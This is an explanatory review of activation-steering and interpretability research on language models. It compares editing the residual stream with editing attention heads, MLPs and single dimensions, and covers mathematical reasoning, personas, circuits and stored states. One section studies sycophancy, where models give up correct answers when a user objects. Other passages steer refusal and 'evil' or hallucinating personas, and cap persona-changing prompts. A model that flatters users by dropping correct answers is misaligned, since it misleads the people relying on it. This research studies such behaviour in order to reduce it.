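Here $v$ is a unit vector along the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, the edit adds $2v$ to a stream at 3 and leaves a stream at 6 unchanged. With suitable settings, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that try to change the model's persona, without lowering performance on four capability tests. But it had a useful effect only when applied at several layers at once, and the best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Steering towards the assistant at a single middle layer also made harmful replies to such prompts less common, so not every edit along the axis needs several layers.

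### One vector for mathematical reasoning

Tone and character might be especially easy to shift. Mathematical reasoning is a harder test, and Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, obtained striking results on it. They did not compute their vectors from contrasting prompts, but trained them by reinforcement learning. All the model's weights stay fixed, and the only thing that changes is one vector added to the stream after one layer, which starts at zero. The model writes 16 answers to each problem and a program checks them. Training then moves the vector along

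$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to problem $x$, $r$ is its reward and $b$ is the average reward for that problem. Answers that did better than average therefore become more likely.

The researchers trained a separate vector for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and Llama3.1-8B-It (32 layers). The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. Layers are numbered from 0, and answers were sampled from the model's probabilities.

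| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B-It |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Layer 0 | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| Layer 5 | 36.9 | 22.3 |
| Layer 9 | 37.6 | 24.7 |
| Layer 12 | 38.1 | 24.5 |
| Layer 16 | 40.1 | 22.7 |
| Layer 20 | 36.6 | 21.9 |
| Layer 23 | 20.9 | 21.1 |
| Layer 24 | 21.1 | 21.4 |
| Layer 25 | 38.2 | 21.9 |
| Penultimate layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
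| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

At the best layer, a single vector recovered 87 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning in Qwen and 88 per cent in Llama. These figures somewhat overstate the vectors' effect, because random sampling greatly lowers the untrained models' accuracy. With greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, the untrained models score 24.8 per cent (Qwen) and 21.5 per cent (Llama) without any edit. The vectors may therefore work partly by making the models' choices less random. But with greedy decoding throughout, the best single vector still recovered 90 per cent of the gain in Qwen (43.9 per cent accuracy, against 46.0 for full fine-tuning) and 74 per cent in Llama (26.6 against 28.4).

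Vectors added at layers 23 and 24 in Qwen perform poorly because they have to pass through the normalisation at the start of layer 25. A vector trained to act just after that step recovered most of the lost performance.

Steering may work at so many layers because all the vectors do the same thing, with an early vector turning into a later one as it travels through the network. Sinii and colleagues tested this in Qwen by measuring how each vector changed the stream at later layers. The change caused by the layer 14 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained for layer 15, but only 0.11 with the one for layer 20. By the end of the network, however, the average changes caused by the vectors were fairly similar to one another, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, except for the last layer's vector, at around 0.21.

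No layers follow that last vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely. In Qwen it mainly favours "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" after each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker. The vector changes how the answer begins, and the unedited layers do the mathematics as the model continues from there.

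The penultimate layer's vector passes through one more layer and relies mostly on that layer's MLP. In Qwen, when the researchers let the vector bypass the whole layer, the gain shrank to roughly that of the last-layer vector. When it bypassed only the attention heads, over half the gain survived. Adding it to the input of any one head's queries or keys made little difference, but adding it to the input of one particular head's values restored the full effect. Even this head was not using the vector to move information between positions. Writing $u_j$ for the normalised stream at position $j$ and $s$ for the vector, the head's output becomes

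$$W_O\sum_j a_{ij} W_V (u_j + s) = W_O\sum_j a_{ij} W_V u_j + W_O W_V s,$$

because the attention weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one. The extra term is the same wherever the head attends. A vector trained to act after the attention heads did just as well, with 38.8 per cent accuracy. In Llama, about 70 per cent of the gain survived without attention, and no single head accounted for the rest.

In Qwen the penultimate vector favours "To" as well, but it also favours line breaks, the markers that begin Python comments, and words about procedure, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution".

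The vectors also carried over to related models to some extent. In a test that used vectors at every layer, those trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94 per cent of the improvement its own vectors gave. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

These results are good evidence that small edits to the residual stream can have large and useful effects. They are weaker evidence for a single "reasoning direction", because vectors at neighbouring layers raised accuracy in different ways, and one did little more than supply a good opening word.

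### Why edits after the whole block can do so much

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, offer a theoretical reason to edit the residual stream rather than one part of a layer. To find where an edit to activations can best imitate fine-tuning, which changes the weights, they compare edits before the MLP, edits to the MLP's output, and edits after the whole block, once the MLP's output has been added to the stream.

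Their first argument rules out the site before the MLP. Many current models use a gated MLP, which computes

$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d\, m, \qquad m = \phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h,$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small edit to $h$ changes $m$ and so changes the output by about $W_d\,\Delta m$. Fine-tuning can produce a change of this kind by altering $W_g$ and $W_u$, but it can also alter $W_d$, which adds a further term, $(\Delta W_d)\,m$. An edit to the MLP's output can supply that term directly. The argument holds only for small changes, because it ignores terms that grow with the square of the edit.

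The second argument is for intervening after the whole block rather than on the MLP's output. For an ordinary steering vector the two sites are equivalent, because the block adds the MLP's output to the stream. The choice matters for adapters, whose edits depend on the current activation. An adapter on the MLP's output can respond only to that output, while one after the block can respond to everything in the stream. In the Llama model the researchers examined, MLP outputs had only 40 to 70 per cent of the magnitude of the block's output.

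An adapter after the block does face a difficulty, because it sees only the sum of the MLP's output and the rest of the stream. One proposition states that if the two parts lie in subspaces that share only the zero vector, a linear adapter can separate them and reproduce any linear edit to the MLP's output exactly. The researchers concede that this assumption usually fails. Their more general theorem gives the error that remains. Let the columns of $X$ be the MLP's outputs on a set of inputs, and those of $Y$ the rest of the stream. If $A_p$ is the edit to be imitated and $A$ the adapter after the block, then

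$$\min_A \frac{\|A(X+Y) - A_pX\|_F^2}{\|A_pX\|_F^2} = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}\,\sin^2\theta_i .$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ of $A_pX$ measure how much of the edit lies along each of its main patterns across the inputs. The angles $\theta_i$ measure how far those patterns are from the ones available in $X+Y$.

Suppose the stream holds a single number and there are two inputs. The MLP outputs 1 on both, and an adapter must imitate an edit that adds another 1 to each output. If the rest of the stream is also 1 on both inputs, adding the MLP's output gives $(2, 2)$, and an adapter that multiplies this by one half produces $(1, 1)$ exactly. But if the rest of the stream is 1 on one input and $-1$ on the other, the sums are $(2, 0)$. The closest multiple of this to $(1, 1)$ is $(1, 0)$, which leaves half the squared error. This matches the formula, since the angle between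 $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ is 45 degrees.

A further proposition shows that fine-tuning and steering can each do things that the other cannot. If a layer computes $x + F(x)$, steering with a linear edit to its output rescales $x$ and $F(x)$ together, whereas fine-tuning the MLP's output weights changes only $F(x)$. For example, if $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which sets negative numbers to zero, getting from $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ to $2x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ takes both methods. Fine-tuning halves the second term, and then steering doubles the total.

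To check this experimentally, the researchers trained small linear adapters after every block in four models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and long inputs. On average, accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, although the adapters had at most 0.04 per cent as many parameters as the model. With one fixed vector per layer, which is closer to ordinary steering, accuracy fell short by an average of 1.7 to 4.7 points.

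The comparisons with other methods are weaker evidence about the choice of site than they seem. ReFT, an earlier method, scored 2.8 to 10.9 points lower with the same number of parameters. But ReFT also edits the residual stream, and in this test it did so at every layer, so the site cannot explain the difference. The comparison with LoFiT is more informative because LoFiT edits attention heads. The fixed vectors did much better than LoFiT on the two Llama models, but slightly worse on Gemma and Qwen. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not fully separate the effects of where and how to edit.

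Even a perfect imitation of fine-tuning would not show that the behaviour originates in the stream. Suppose fine-tuning changed only a few attention heads in layer 3, so that the original and fine-tuned models have identical weights in every later layer. A researcher could take the difference between their streams after layer 10, add it to the original model's stream at every position, and obtain exactly the fine-tuned model's output. The same would work after layer 20. The stream is a good place to imitate fine-tuning because the effects of all earlier components pass through it, but for the same reason neither experiment would show that the change came from heads in layer 3.

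### What the view explains well

The strongest evidence for the residual-stream view is that steering, a simple operation, changes many different behaviours. Zeng and colleagues steered traits that started below their threshold, and raised 28 of 29 in Qwen3-8B and 18 of 23 in gpt-oss-20b. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviours, including hallucination, persuasion and refusal, in which probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Other researchers have steered political slant from the middle layers. Steering fails on some tasks, and the best layer varies between models, but steering has a good chance of raising a new trait that has room to rise.

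The view also explains why the edits take so little work. If the model already has a direction for a trait, and later components already respond to it, a few thousand numbers are enough to make the edit, and for many traits a simple subtraction produces them. Most of the work is in finding the right layer and strength, which took Zeng and colleagues an average of 9.6 hours per trait on a single GPU for Qwen3-8B.

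The view that residual-stream directions cause behaviour also explains why steering at one kind of site can change such different behaviours. Sarcasm, refusal and the style of a mathematical solution may well depend on different heads and neurons, but those components all read the same stream. Anyone who traces behaviour to particular components still has to explain why researchers can so often change it without knowing which components those are.

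## The case that behaviour is spread over different components

On the component view, steering often works because the residual stream carries the output of the components that produce the behaviour. If a refusal depends on a dozen heads and a few hundred neurons, a researcher can change the outcome by steering the stream without knowing which of them produced it, but would still have to identify them to explain the behaviour fully.

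### What a heterogeneous mechanism looks like

A heterogeneous mechanism combines different kinds of components with different roles, and the combination varies by behaviour. Some of this follows from the architecture. For example, a behaviour that depends on an earlier remark by the user requires attention heads. Researchers associate MLP neurons more with stored knowledge.

Components of the same kind can also have different roles. The classic example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2022. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Attention heads perform nearly all of the computation. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that information to keep later heads, called name movers, from attending to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead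 and copy it to the last position, where it becomes the prediction. A researcher could add a vector for "Mary" at that position and get the same answer, but would learn little about how the model chose between the two names.

The same task illustrates how the mix of components varies. Li and Subramani tested it in newer models and found that removing the MLP neurons that seemed most important for it left accuracy unchanged, while removing the most important heads and whole MLP blocks lowered it. For addition, removing either the neurons or the heads and blocks lowered accuracy.

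The component view also suggests that an edit close to where a behaviour arises should work better than an edit to the stream as a whole, because the stream at any layer also contains everything else the model is representing. Several studies from 2026 bear on this prediction.

### Steering sycophancy at different sites

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that give a correct answer and abandon it when the user objects. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, then challenged each answer with remarks like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained linear probes to distinguish replies that abandoned the original answer from replies that kept it, and steered the models with the probes' weight vectors.

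In Gemma-3, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 15, and the best probe on an MLP reached 97.3 per cent. Only a small group of attention heads, in the middle layers, gave high accuracy. Steering the residual stream worked less well than its probe accuracy would suggest. The table gives the results in per cent, where "Abandoned" is the share of correct first answers that became incorrect after the challenge.

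| Intervention | Gemma-3: accuracy after challenge | Gemma-3: abandoned | Llama 3.2: accuracy after challenge | Llama 3.2: abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 40.7 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 48.1 | 40.7 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Attention heads | 53.6 | 34.4 | 49.3 | 25.0 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 42.7 | 45.1 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| MLP | 39.6 | 43.9 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
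| MLP, random direction | 45.1 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 44.7 |
| Residual stream | 46.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 44.2 |

Steering the heads worked best in both models. But in Llama, a simple instruction to stay truthful raised accuracy almost as much, and in Gemma-3 the instruction did slightly better than steering the stream. The random directions reduced the share of abandoned answers in Llama by 7 to 9 points, so the similar reduction from steering the stream may have little to do with sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues report no random control for the stream itself.

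Steering the heads in Gemma-3 was meant to make the model keep correct answers when challenged, but more than half of the 11-point accuracy gain came from the model correcting wrong first answers. Before steering, the model kept a correct first answer after the challenge on about 31 per cent of all questions and corrected a wrong one on about 12 per cent. Steering raised these figures to about 36 and 18 per cent. In Llama, the whole gain came from keeping correct answers.

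The comparison favours the heads. Genadi and colleagues searched over the number of heads and the strength of the edit, and could select heads from anywhere in the network, but they edited the stream at only one layer at a time. They do not state how many heads produced the figures in the table, so the sizes of the edits cannot be compared. Editing more layers does not always help. When they steered four MLP layers in Llama at the same strength per layer, accuracy after the challenge was 36.0 per cent, compared with 41.5 per cent when they steered one. Nearly all the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the test set was that size, the heads' lead over the stream is 11 questions in Gemma-3 and 17 in Llama.

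The effect carried over unevenly to other question sets. On MMLU, steering the heads reduced the share of abandoned answers from 52.0 to 44.4 per cent in Gemma-3 and from 63.9 to 58.8 per cent in Llama. On ARC, a set of science questions, the share fell by 7 points in Llama and by less than 1 point in Gemma-3.

Genadi and colleagues compared attention in the 32 heads in Gemma-3 with the most accurate probes and the 32 with the least accurate. The first group attended mainly to the user's objection and to the model's own apologetic phrases, while the second spread its attention over the whole conversation. They suggest that steering helps by reducing attention to the objection. But adding a vector to a head's output does not change where that head attends, and can at most change where heads in later layers attend.

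A comparison with truthfulness supports the idea that each behaviour has its own mix of components. When the analysis was repeated with a direction from earlier work that tracks whether a statement is true, only about a third of the top 32 heads were the same. Steering along the truthfulness direction made both first and second answers more accurate, but barely changed how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

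### Three heads for a persona

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison, using six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser") in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They were concerned that strong steering along persona vectors makes text incoherent. At high strength, for example, Qwen steered towards humour produced long runs of the word "like". MMLU accuracy barely changed even when the text was incoherent, so standard benchmarks can miss this damage.

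To find where a persona arises, they computed its vector at the input and output of every attention and MLP sublayer. In Qwen, the vector's direction in the stream changed gradually over the early layers, then sharply at the attention step of layer 20, and stayed stable from there on. In Llama, the sharp change came at layer 14. They then scored each head in that layer by its share of the change:

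$$s_k = (W_O^{(k)} u_k) \cdot v, \qquad v = \sum_k W_O^{(k)} u_k$$

Here $u_k$ is the difference in means for head $k$'s output, $W_O^{(k)}$ is the head's output matrix, and $v$ is the difference in means for the output of the whole attention sublayer. The scores add up to the squared length of $v$, so each one measures how much a head contributes to $v$, the sublayer's persona vector. In Llama, the same three heads had high scores for all six personas. Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen also had high scores for all six, but the researchers steered three heads in layer 19 for hallucination.

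To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and set high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in layers 15 and 19 as well. Trait scores dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU accuracy held steady. Removing random heads had no such effect.

For the comparison of sites, they steered at many strengths, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Let $t(c)$ be the highest trait score that a method reaches while keeping coherence at $c$ or above. The method's overall score is the average of $t(c)$ over the range of acceptable coherence,

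$$\frac{1}{c_{\max} - 80}\int_{80}^{c_{\max}} t(c)\,dc ,$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest coherence that every method could reach. When the goal was to make an ordinary Qwen model humorous, the three heads scored 60.7, the stream just after attention 29.6, and the stream after the MLP 17.8. Each persona had one test of amplifying it and one of suppressing it, which makes 12 tests per model. The three heads did best in 11 of them in Qwen and 9 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama came from amplifying the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, where the stream just after attention did best. For hallucination, it scored 56.3 against 38.5 for the heads.

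This design controls fairly well for the size of the edit, because it compares methods at equal coherence rather than equal strength. It also edits every site at the same layer, but Izawa and colleagues chose that layer because editing the attention output had the largest effect there. In Llama they compared sites at layer 14, although earlier in the paper they had steered the stream at layer 16, which a previous study had found most effective. The difference between the heads and the stream might have been smaller if each had been edited at its own best layer.

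The effects are also less localised in larger models. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, heads with these effects appeared in several layers. In the Qwen3 model, the most effective layer differed between traits.

### Choosing heads by their causal effect

Both of these studies started from properties of the activations, either how well a probe could read them or how they changed between layers. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, instead select heads by the effect of intervening on them. They start with pairs of prompts that differ slightly but produce very different long replies. For example, when a user asks for a critique of a haiku, the model praises it after "I love this haiku" and criticises it after "I hate this haiku". The researchers estimate how much each head shifts the model from one reply towards the other, then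 steer the heads with the largest effects.

They tested this on inducing refusal, reducing sycophancy and turning prose into verse, in Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B. They edited the chosen heads in three ways: adding a difference in means, overwriting the output with an average from the contrasting prompts, and applying a learned edit. A steered reply counted as a success only if it received top marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency.

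Averaged over all strengths and numbers of heads, choosing heads by patching each one led to successful steering 40 per cent of the time, as did a faster, gradient-based approximation of patching. The rate was 34 per cent for choosing heads by probe accuracy, 27 per cent for choosing them at random, and 26 per cent for a third causal method, which knocks heads out. These averages include many poor settings. With the difference in means, the best setting that used less than a tenth of the heads succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The exception was refusal in SOLAR, at 64 per cent.

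At least one of the three causal variants beat probes in 19 of the 27 combinations of model, task and editing method. Probes tied with the best variant in 3 combinations and beat all three variants in 5. Their largest lead was on verse in Qwen with the overwriting method, where they succeeded 45 per cent of the time and the best causal variant 20 per cent. With the difference in means, the method closest to ordinary steering, a causal variant won in 8 of 9 cases.

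Behaviours also differed in how much the choice of heads mattered. Steering a random 3 per cent of the heads eliminated sycophancy on the data used to build the vectors, while verse depended on a much smaller set of heads. But steering transferred least well for sycophancy, with a success rate of only 10 to 30 per cent on new datasets, compared with 40 to 80 per cent for refusal.

The study did not test steering the residual stream, so it does not settle whether steering heads works better than steering the stream. The nearest equivalent it tested was editing every head at once, which in a standard transformer amounts to adding one fixed vector to the stream in each layer. On some models and tasks, this worked about as well as steering selected heads. It sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant, but at low strength it reduced MMLU accuracy very little, and by less than steering a small,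 well-chosen set of heads did. Narrow edits are therefore not always gentler. One likely reason is that the best settings for small sets of heads usually multiplied the vector by 6 to 10, while the edit to all heads used it at its original size.

### Parts of a single head

Even a head may be too large a unit. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that the activations of a head or an MLP mix helpful, irrelevant and harmful elements. Their starting point is that multiplying a vector by a matrix gives a sum over the matrix's columns:

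$$W x = \sum_i x_i\, W_{:,i}$$

Changing one number $x_i$ changes how much of one column the model adds. Different columns favour different output words, so editing the whole vector strengthens all of them together.

Steering one attention head in layer 27 of Llama-2-7B improved the model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 70.52 per cent without steering, 73.70 per cent when all 128 dimensions of the head were steered, and 74.53 per cent when only dimension 84 was steered. Steering some other single dimensions lowered accuracy. Steering four helpful dimensions together raised accuracy further, but adding two harmful ones reduced the gain.

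Dimension 84 was the best of about 32 that the researchers tried in this head, and picking the best of many usually overstates its effect. They also show that steering it makes "yes" more likely on a question whose answer is yes. But if the model had been answering "no" too often, an edit that simply favours "yes" would improve accuracy without improving the model's understanding of any question.

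The individual dimensions of a head are a somewhat arbitrary unit as well. Multiplying $W_V$ by an invertible matrix $R$, and $W_O$ by its inverse, leaves the head's function unchanged because

$$(W_O R^{-1})(R W_V) = W_O W_V ,$$

but the dimensions in between are now different. There could therefore be an identical model in which no single dimension behaves like number 84. MLP neurons are better defined, since the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

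Feng and colleagues turn the idea into a method that selects up to 100 dimensions across the network whose values most consistently separate good answers from bad ones. The method then increases or decreases each dimension in proportion to its current value. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five tests of common sense and arithmetic.

| Edit | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
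| None | 56.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Residual stream (contrastive activation addition) | 58.5 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| Whole heads (best earlier method) | 59.5 | 82.1 | 80.8 |
| Up to 100 dimensions in heads | 59.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Up to 100 dimensions in MLPs | 61.3 | 84.0 | 81.5 |

Whether editing attention heads or MLPs worked better depended on the task. In all three models, editing heads did better on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and editing MLPs did better on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun or a blank refers to. Some of these differences were under one point, but they fit the claim that different tasks use different kinds of components.

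The lead over steering the residual stream has more than one cause, because the methods differ in how they edit as well as where. When Feng and colleagues replaced the proportional edit to MLPs in Gemma-2 with a fixed vector, accuracy fell from 83.96 to 82.05 per cent, which removed about two-thirds of the lead. Proportional edits have an advantage because they adapt to the prompt.

### The reply that heads write to the stream

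Supporters of the residual-stream view can reply that a head affects the model's behaviour only by writing to the stream. This reply is strong for the persona experiment, because adding a fixed vector to a head's output in Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 is equivalent to editing the stream. Three of the sites that Izawa and colleagues compared (the selected heads, the attention output and the stream after attention) therefore differ only in the vector added.

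Suppose the difference in means for the stream after attention is $(4, 3)$, where the three selected heads wrote $(4, 0)$ and earlier layers wrote $(0, 3)$. If the second number reflects sentence length more than humour, adding $(4, 3)$ disturbs the text more than necessary. Adding $(4, 0)$ to the stream gives exactly the same result as editing the three heads. On this reading, the experiment shows that looking at heads is a good way to find a clean direction in the stream.

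Component researchers can accept that the edits are equivalent and still cite the ablation as evidence about how the model normally produces a persona. When Izawa and colleagues removed the high-scoring heads, a model told to adopt a persona largely failed to do so. The equivalence between edits does not explain this result. The evidence would be stronger if Izawa and colleagues had also removed the persona direction from the stream and compared the two effects.

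The reply applies less well to sycophancy. In Gemma-3, a head edit is not exactly equivalent to a stream edit, because of the model's extra normalisation. In Llama 3.2 the equivalence is exact, but editing heads in several layers amounts to adding a separate vector to the stream at each of those layers. A fair comparison would use a stream edit at several layers, which Genadi and colleagues did not try.

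Like the evidence for the residual-stream view, these comparisons are also limited to a few behaviours and small models. The direct comparisons between heads and the stream cover sycophancy, six personas, and a handful of benchmarks, mostly in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

### Four tests of a head's role

A good place to steer is one thing, and a head with an identifiable job is another. Researchers often assign a job to a head after it passes a few standard tests. Philip Quirke, a researcher at the company Martian, examined whether these tests are enough. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied four of them:

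1. Ablation: does removing the head damage this kind of task more than others?
2. Readability: can a simple classifier tell from the head's activation which task the model is doing?
3. Same-prompt repair: after ablation, does restoring the head's original activation at the prompt's tokens undo most of the damage?
4. Transfer: does moving the activation into a different prompt make the model carry out the original prompt's computation there?

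The fourth test is the hardest. If a head holds an instruction such as "add", moving that instruction into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add instead.

Quirke studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. In one case, ablating five heads in Qwen reduced the log-probability of the correct answer to clock-time problems by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. On the other kinds of prompt, the reduction was at most 0.486. A classifier could read task information from the most important of the five, the first head in the first layer, and restoring that head's activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing it.

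He then copied this head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 in the control, where the copied activation came from another subtraction prompt. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers rose too. The head evidently carried something that made many answers of this type more likely, rather than an instruction to add.

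Quirke gives eight representative cases in which a head or group of heads passed the first three tests but failed the fourth. In some, the copied activation had almost no effect. For one Llama digit head, the change was 0.001. In others, the effect was in the wrong direction or just as large on the controls.

Quirke's method would also give these results if it could never detect a transfer, so he checked whether it could. He took a function vector, computed from average activations on prompts that demonstrate a task, and added it to Qwen's stream on prompts that left the task open. Success on a comparison task rose from 26.7 to 80 per cent. But when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite task, the same vector had no effect. The check therefore covers only open prompts, whereas his heads failed in the harder case, where the prompt contains a competing instruction.

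The evidence is also incomplete because Quirke ran the full transfer test in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and only on attention heads. MLPs might hold the instruction, or several heads might hold it jointly. His results show that the first three tests do not establish a portable role, but he says explicitly that the results do not rule out some part of the model having one.

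A direction in the residual stream did no better on a related test. Quirke used problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$ and found a direction in Qwen's stream that clearly separated addition from subtraction. Adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The same happened with $(a \pm b) + c$. In the multiplication problems, the edit strongly affected the output only when switching one way, so the failure to switch the other way is weak evidence. Still, the experiment is a counterexample to the assumption that a direction which separates two behaviours will switch between them.

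### How stable circuits are

Finding individual heads that matter is not enough to support the component view. If a task has its own mechanism, the model should use mostly the same components on every example of it, and those components should matter more for that task than for others. Li and Subramani call these properties consistency and specificity, and measured both in five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions.

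For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts by estimated importance and kept the top 10 per cent. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these lists. To measure specificity, they ablated each circuit and compared the damage. Writing $\Delta_A^B$ for the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

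$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

A gap of zero means that removing another task's circuit does as much harm, on average, as removing the task's own. Li and Subramani did this with two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP, at two levels of detail.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | MLP neurons, EAP-IG | MLP neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
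| Typical share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit (per cent) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but had very little in common from one example to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers also tried features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into more interpretable elements. The features behaved much like neurons, so using them did not produce circuits that were both specific and consistent.

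Specificity was low partly because MLP blocks are large and do many jobs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which sent most of its attention to the start of the text, a common pattern for heads with no particular information to move. Addition was a partial exception to the overlap between tasks. Removing the components that belonged only to its circuit eliminated 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks.

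A circuit may also reflect the method that found it more than the task it is supposed to explain. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts in both, divided by the number in either. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

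This is a problem for the claim that each behaviour has its own mix of components. The mix of whole heads and MLP blocks looks much the same for tasks as different as addition and science questions. The mix of neurons does differ between tasks, but it also differs so much between examples of one task that there may be no single mix to describe. Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit might be better understood as a loose set of parts that varies with the input.

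## Does effective steering use the model's own mechanism?

An edit to the residual stream may change the output through the process that normally produces the behaviour or through a different one. In the two-token model, an edit at position 2 changed the answer even though that position contained no information about the country. If steering vectors for refusal or sarcasm also work through a different process, they are useful for control but provide little evidence about where the behaviour comes from. The output looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart researchers have to find out what later layers do with the edited activation.

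### Editing a stored state

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Because the researchers chose the rules, they knew what a model should write next if it was computing from an edited state.

The states come from two mathematical groups with eight elements each, $D_8$ and $Q_8$. The elements of $D_8$ correspond to the positions of a square card, which has four possible rotations and can lie face up or face down. The moves are quarter turns and flips. The model writes each state as two tokens. The first gives whether the number of quarter turns so far is odd and whether the number of flips is odd, neither of which depends on the order of the moves. The second gives one bit that does depend on the order, called the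 hidden bit. For a face-up card, this bit distinguishes 0 degrees from 180, and 90 from 270. $Q_8$ has the same first token but a different rule for the hidden bit.

Suppose the card is face up at 90 degrees and the text says so. The researchers leave the text alone and edit the stream at the hidden-bit token, at layer 12. They add the difference between the average activations for 270 degrees and for 90 degrees, keeping only the part that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace estimated from other examples. The correct next state now depends on which state the model uses:

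| State the model computes from | After a clockwise quarter turn | After an anticlockwise quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees (as written) | 180 degrees | 0 degrees |
| 270 degrees (as edited) | 0 degrees | 180 degrees |

The model's next hidden bit matched the edited state in 80 per cent of cases for $Q_8$ and 91 per cent for $D_8$. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in the dimensions outside the chosen subspace, produced a match about 2 per cent of the time.

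An edit that only pushed the model towards writing "0 degrees" would also look successful after a clockwise turn, but would give the wrong result after an anticlockwise one. Shih and colleagues therefore kept the edited state and swapped the move. The model gave the result for the actual move more often than the result for the other move, by 57 percentage points in $Q_8$ and 68 in $D_8$. In another control, they inserted the activation from a real example in which the same state had led to a different next bit. The model applied the current move 80 per cent of the time in $Q_8$ and 90 per cent in $D_8$, and otherwise copied the result from that example. These controls are similar to Quirke's transfer test but stricter, and here the edit passes.

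This is strong evidence that a small part of the stream can hold a variable the model computes with. The edit was also at the natural scale, since it added the difference between two averages once. One dimension was enough for the full effect in $Q_8$, and two were enough in $D_8$. The main results held in a second model, Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93 and 94 per cent. When the original model wrote its own sequence of states instead of receiving a correct one, agreement stayed at 90 per cent in $D_8$ but fell to 66 per cent in $Q_8$, below the 70 per cent pass mark the researchers had set in advance.

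However, the training created this variable. The original pretrained model and a version fine-tuned only on final answers both scored at chance on the same test. The experiment therefore shows what the residual stream can hold after suitable training, but not whether ordinary models store refusal or sarcasm in the same way.

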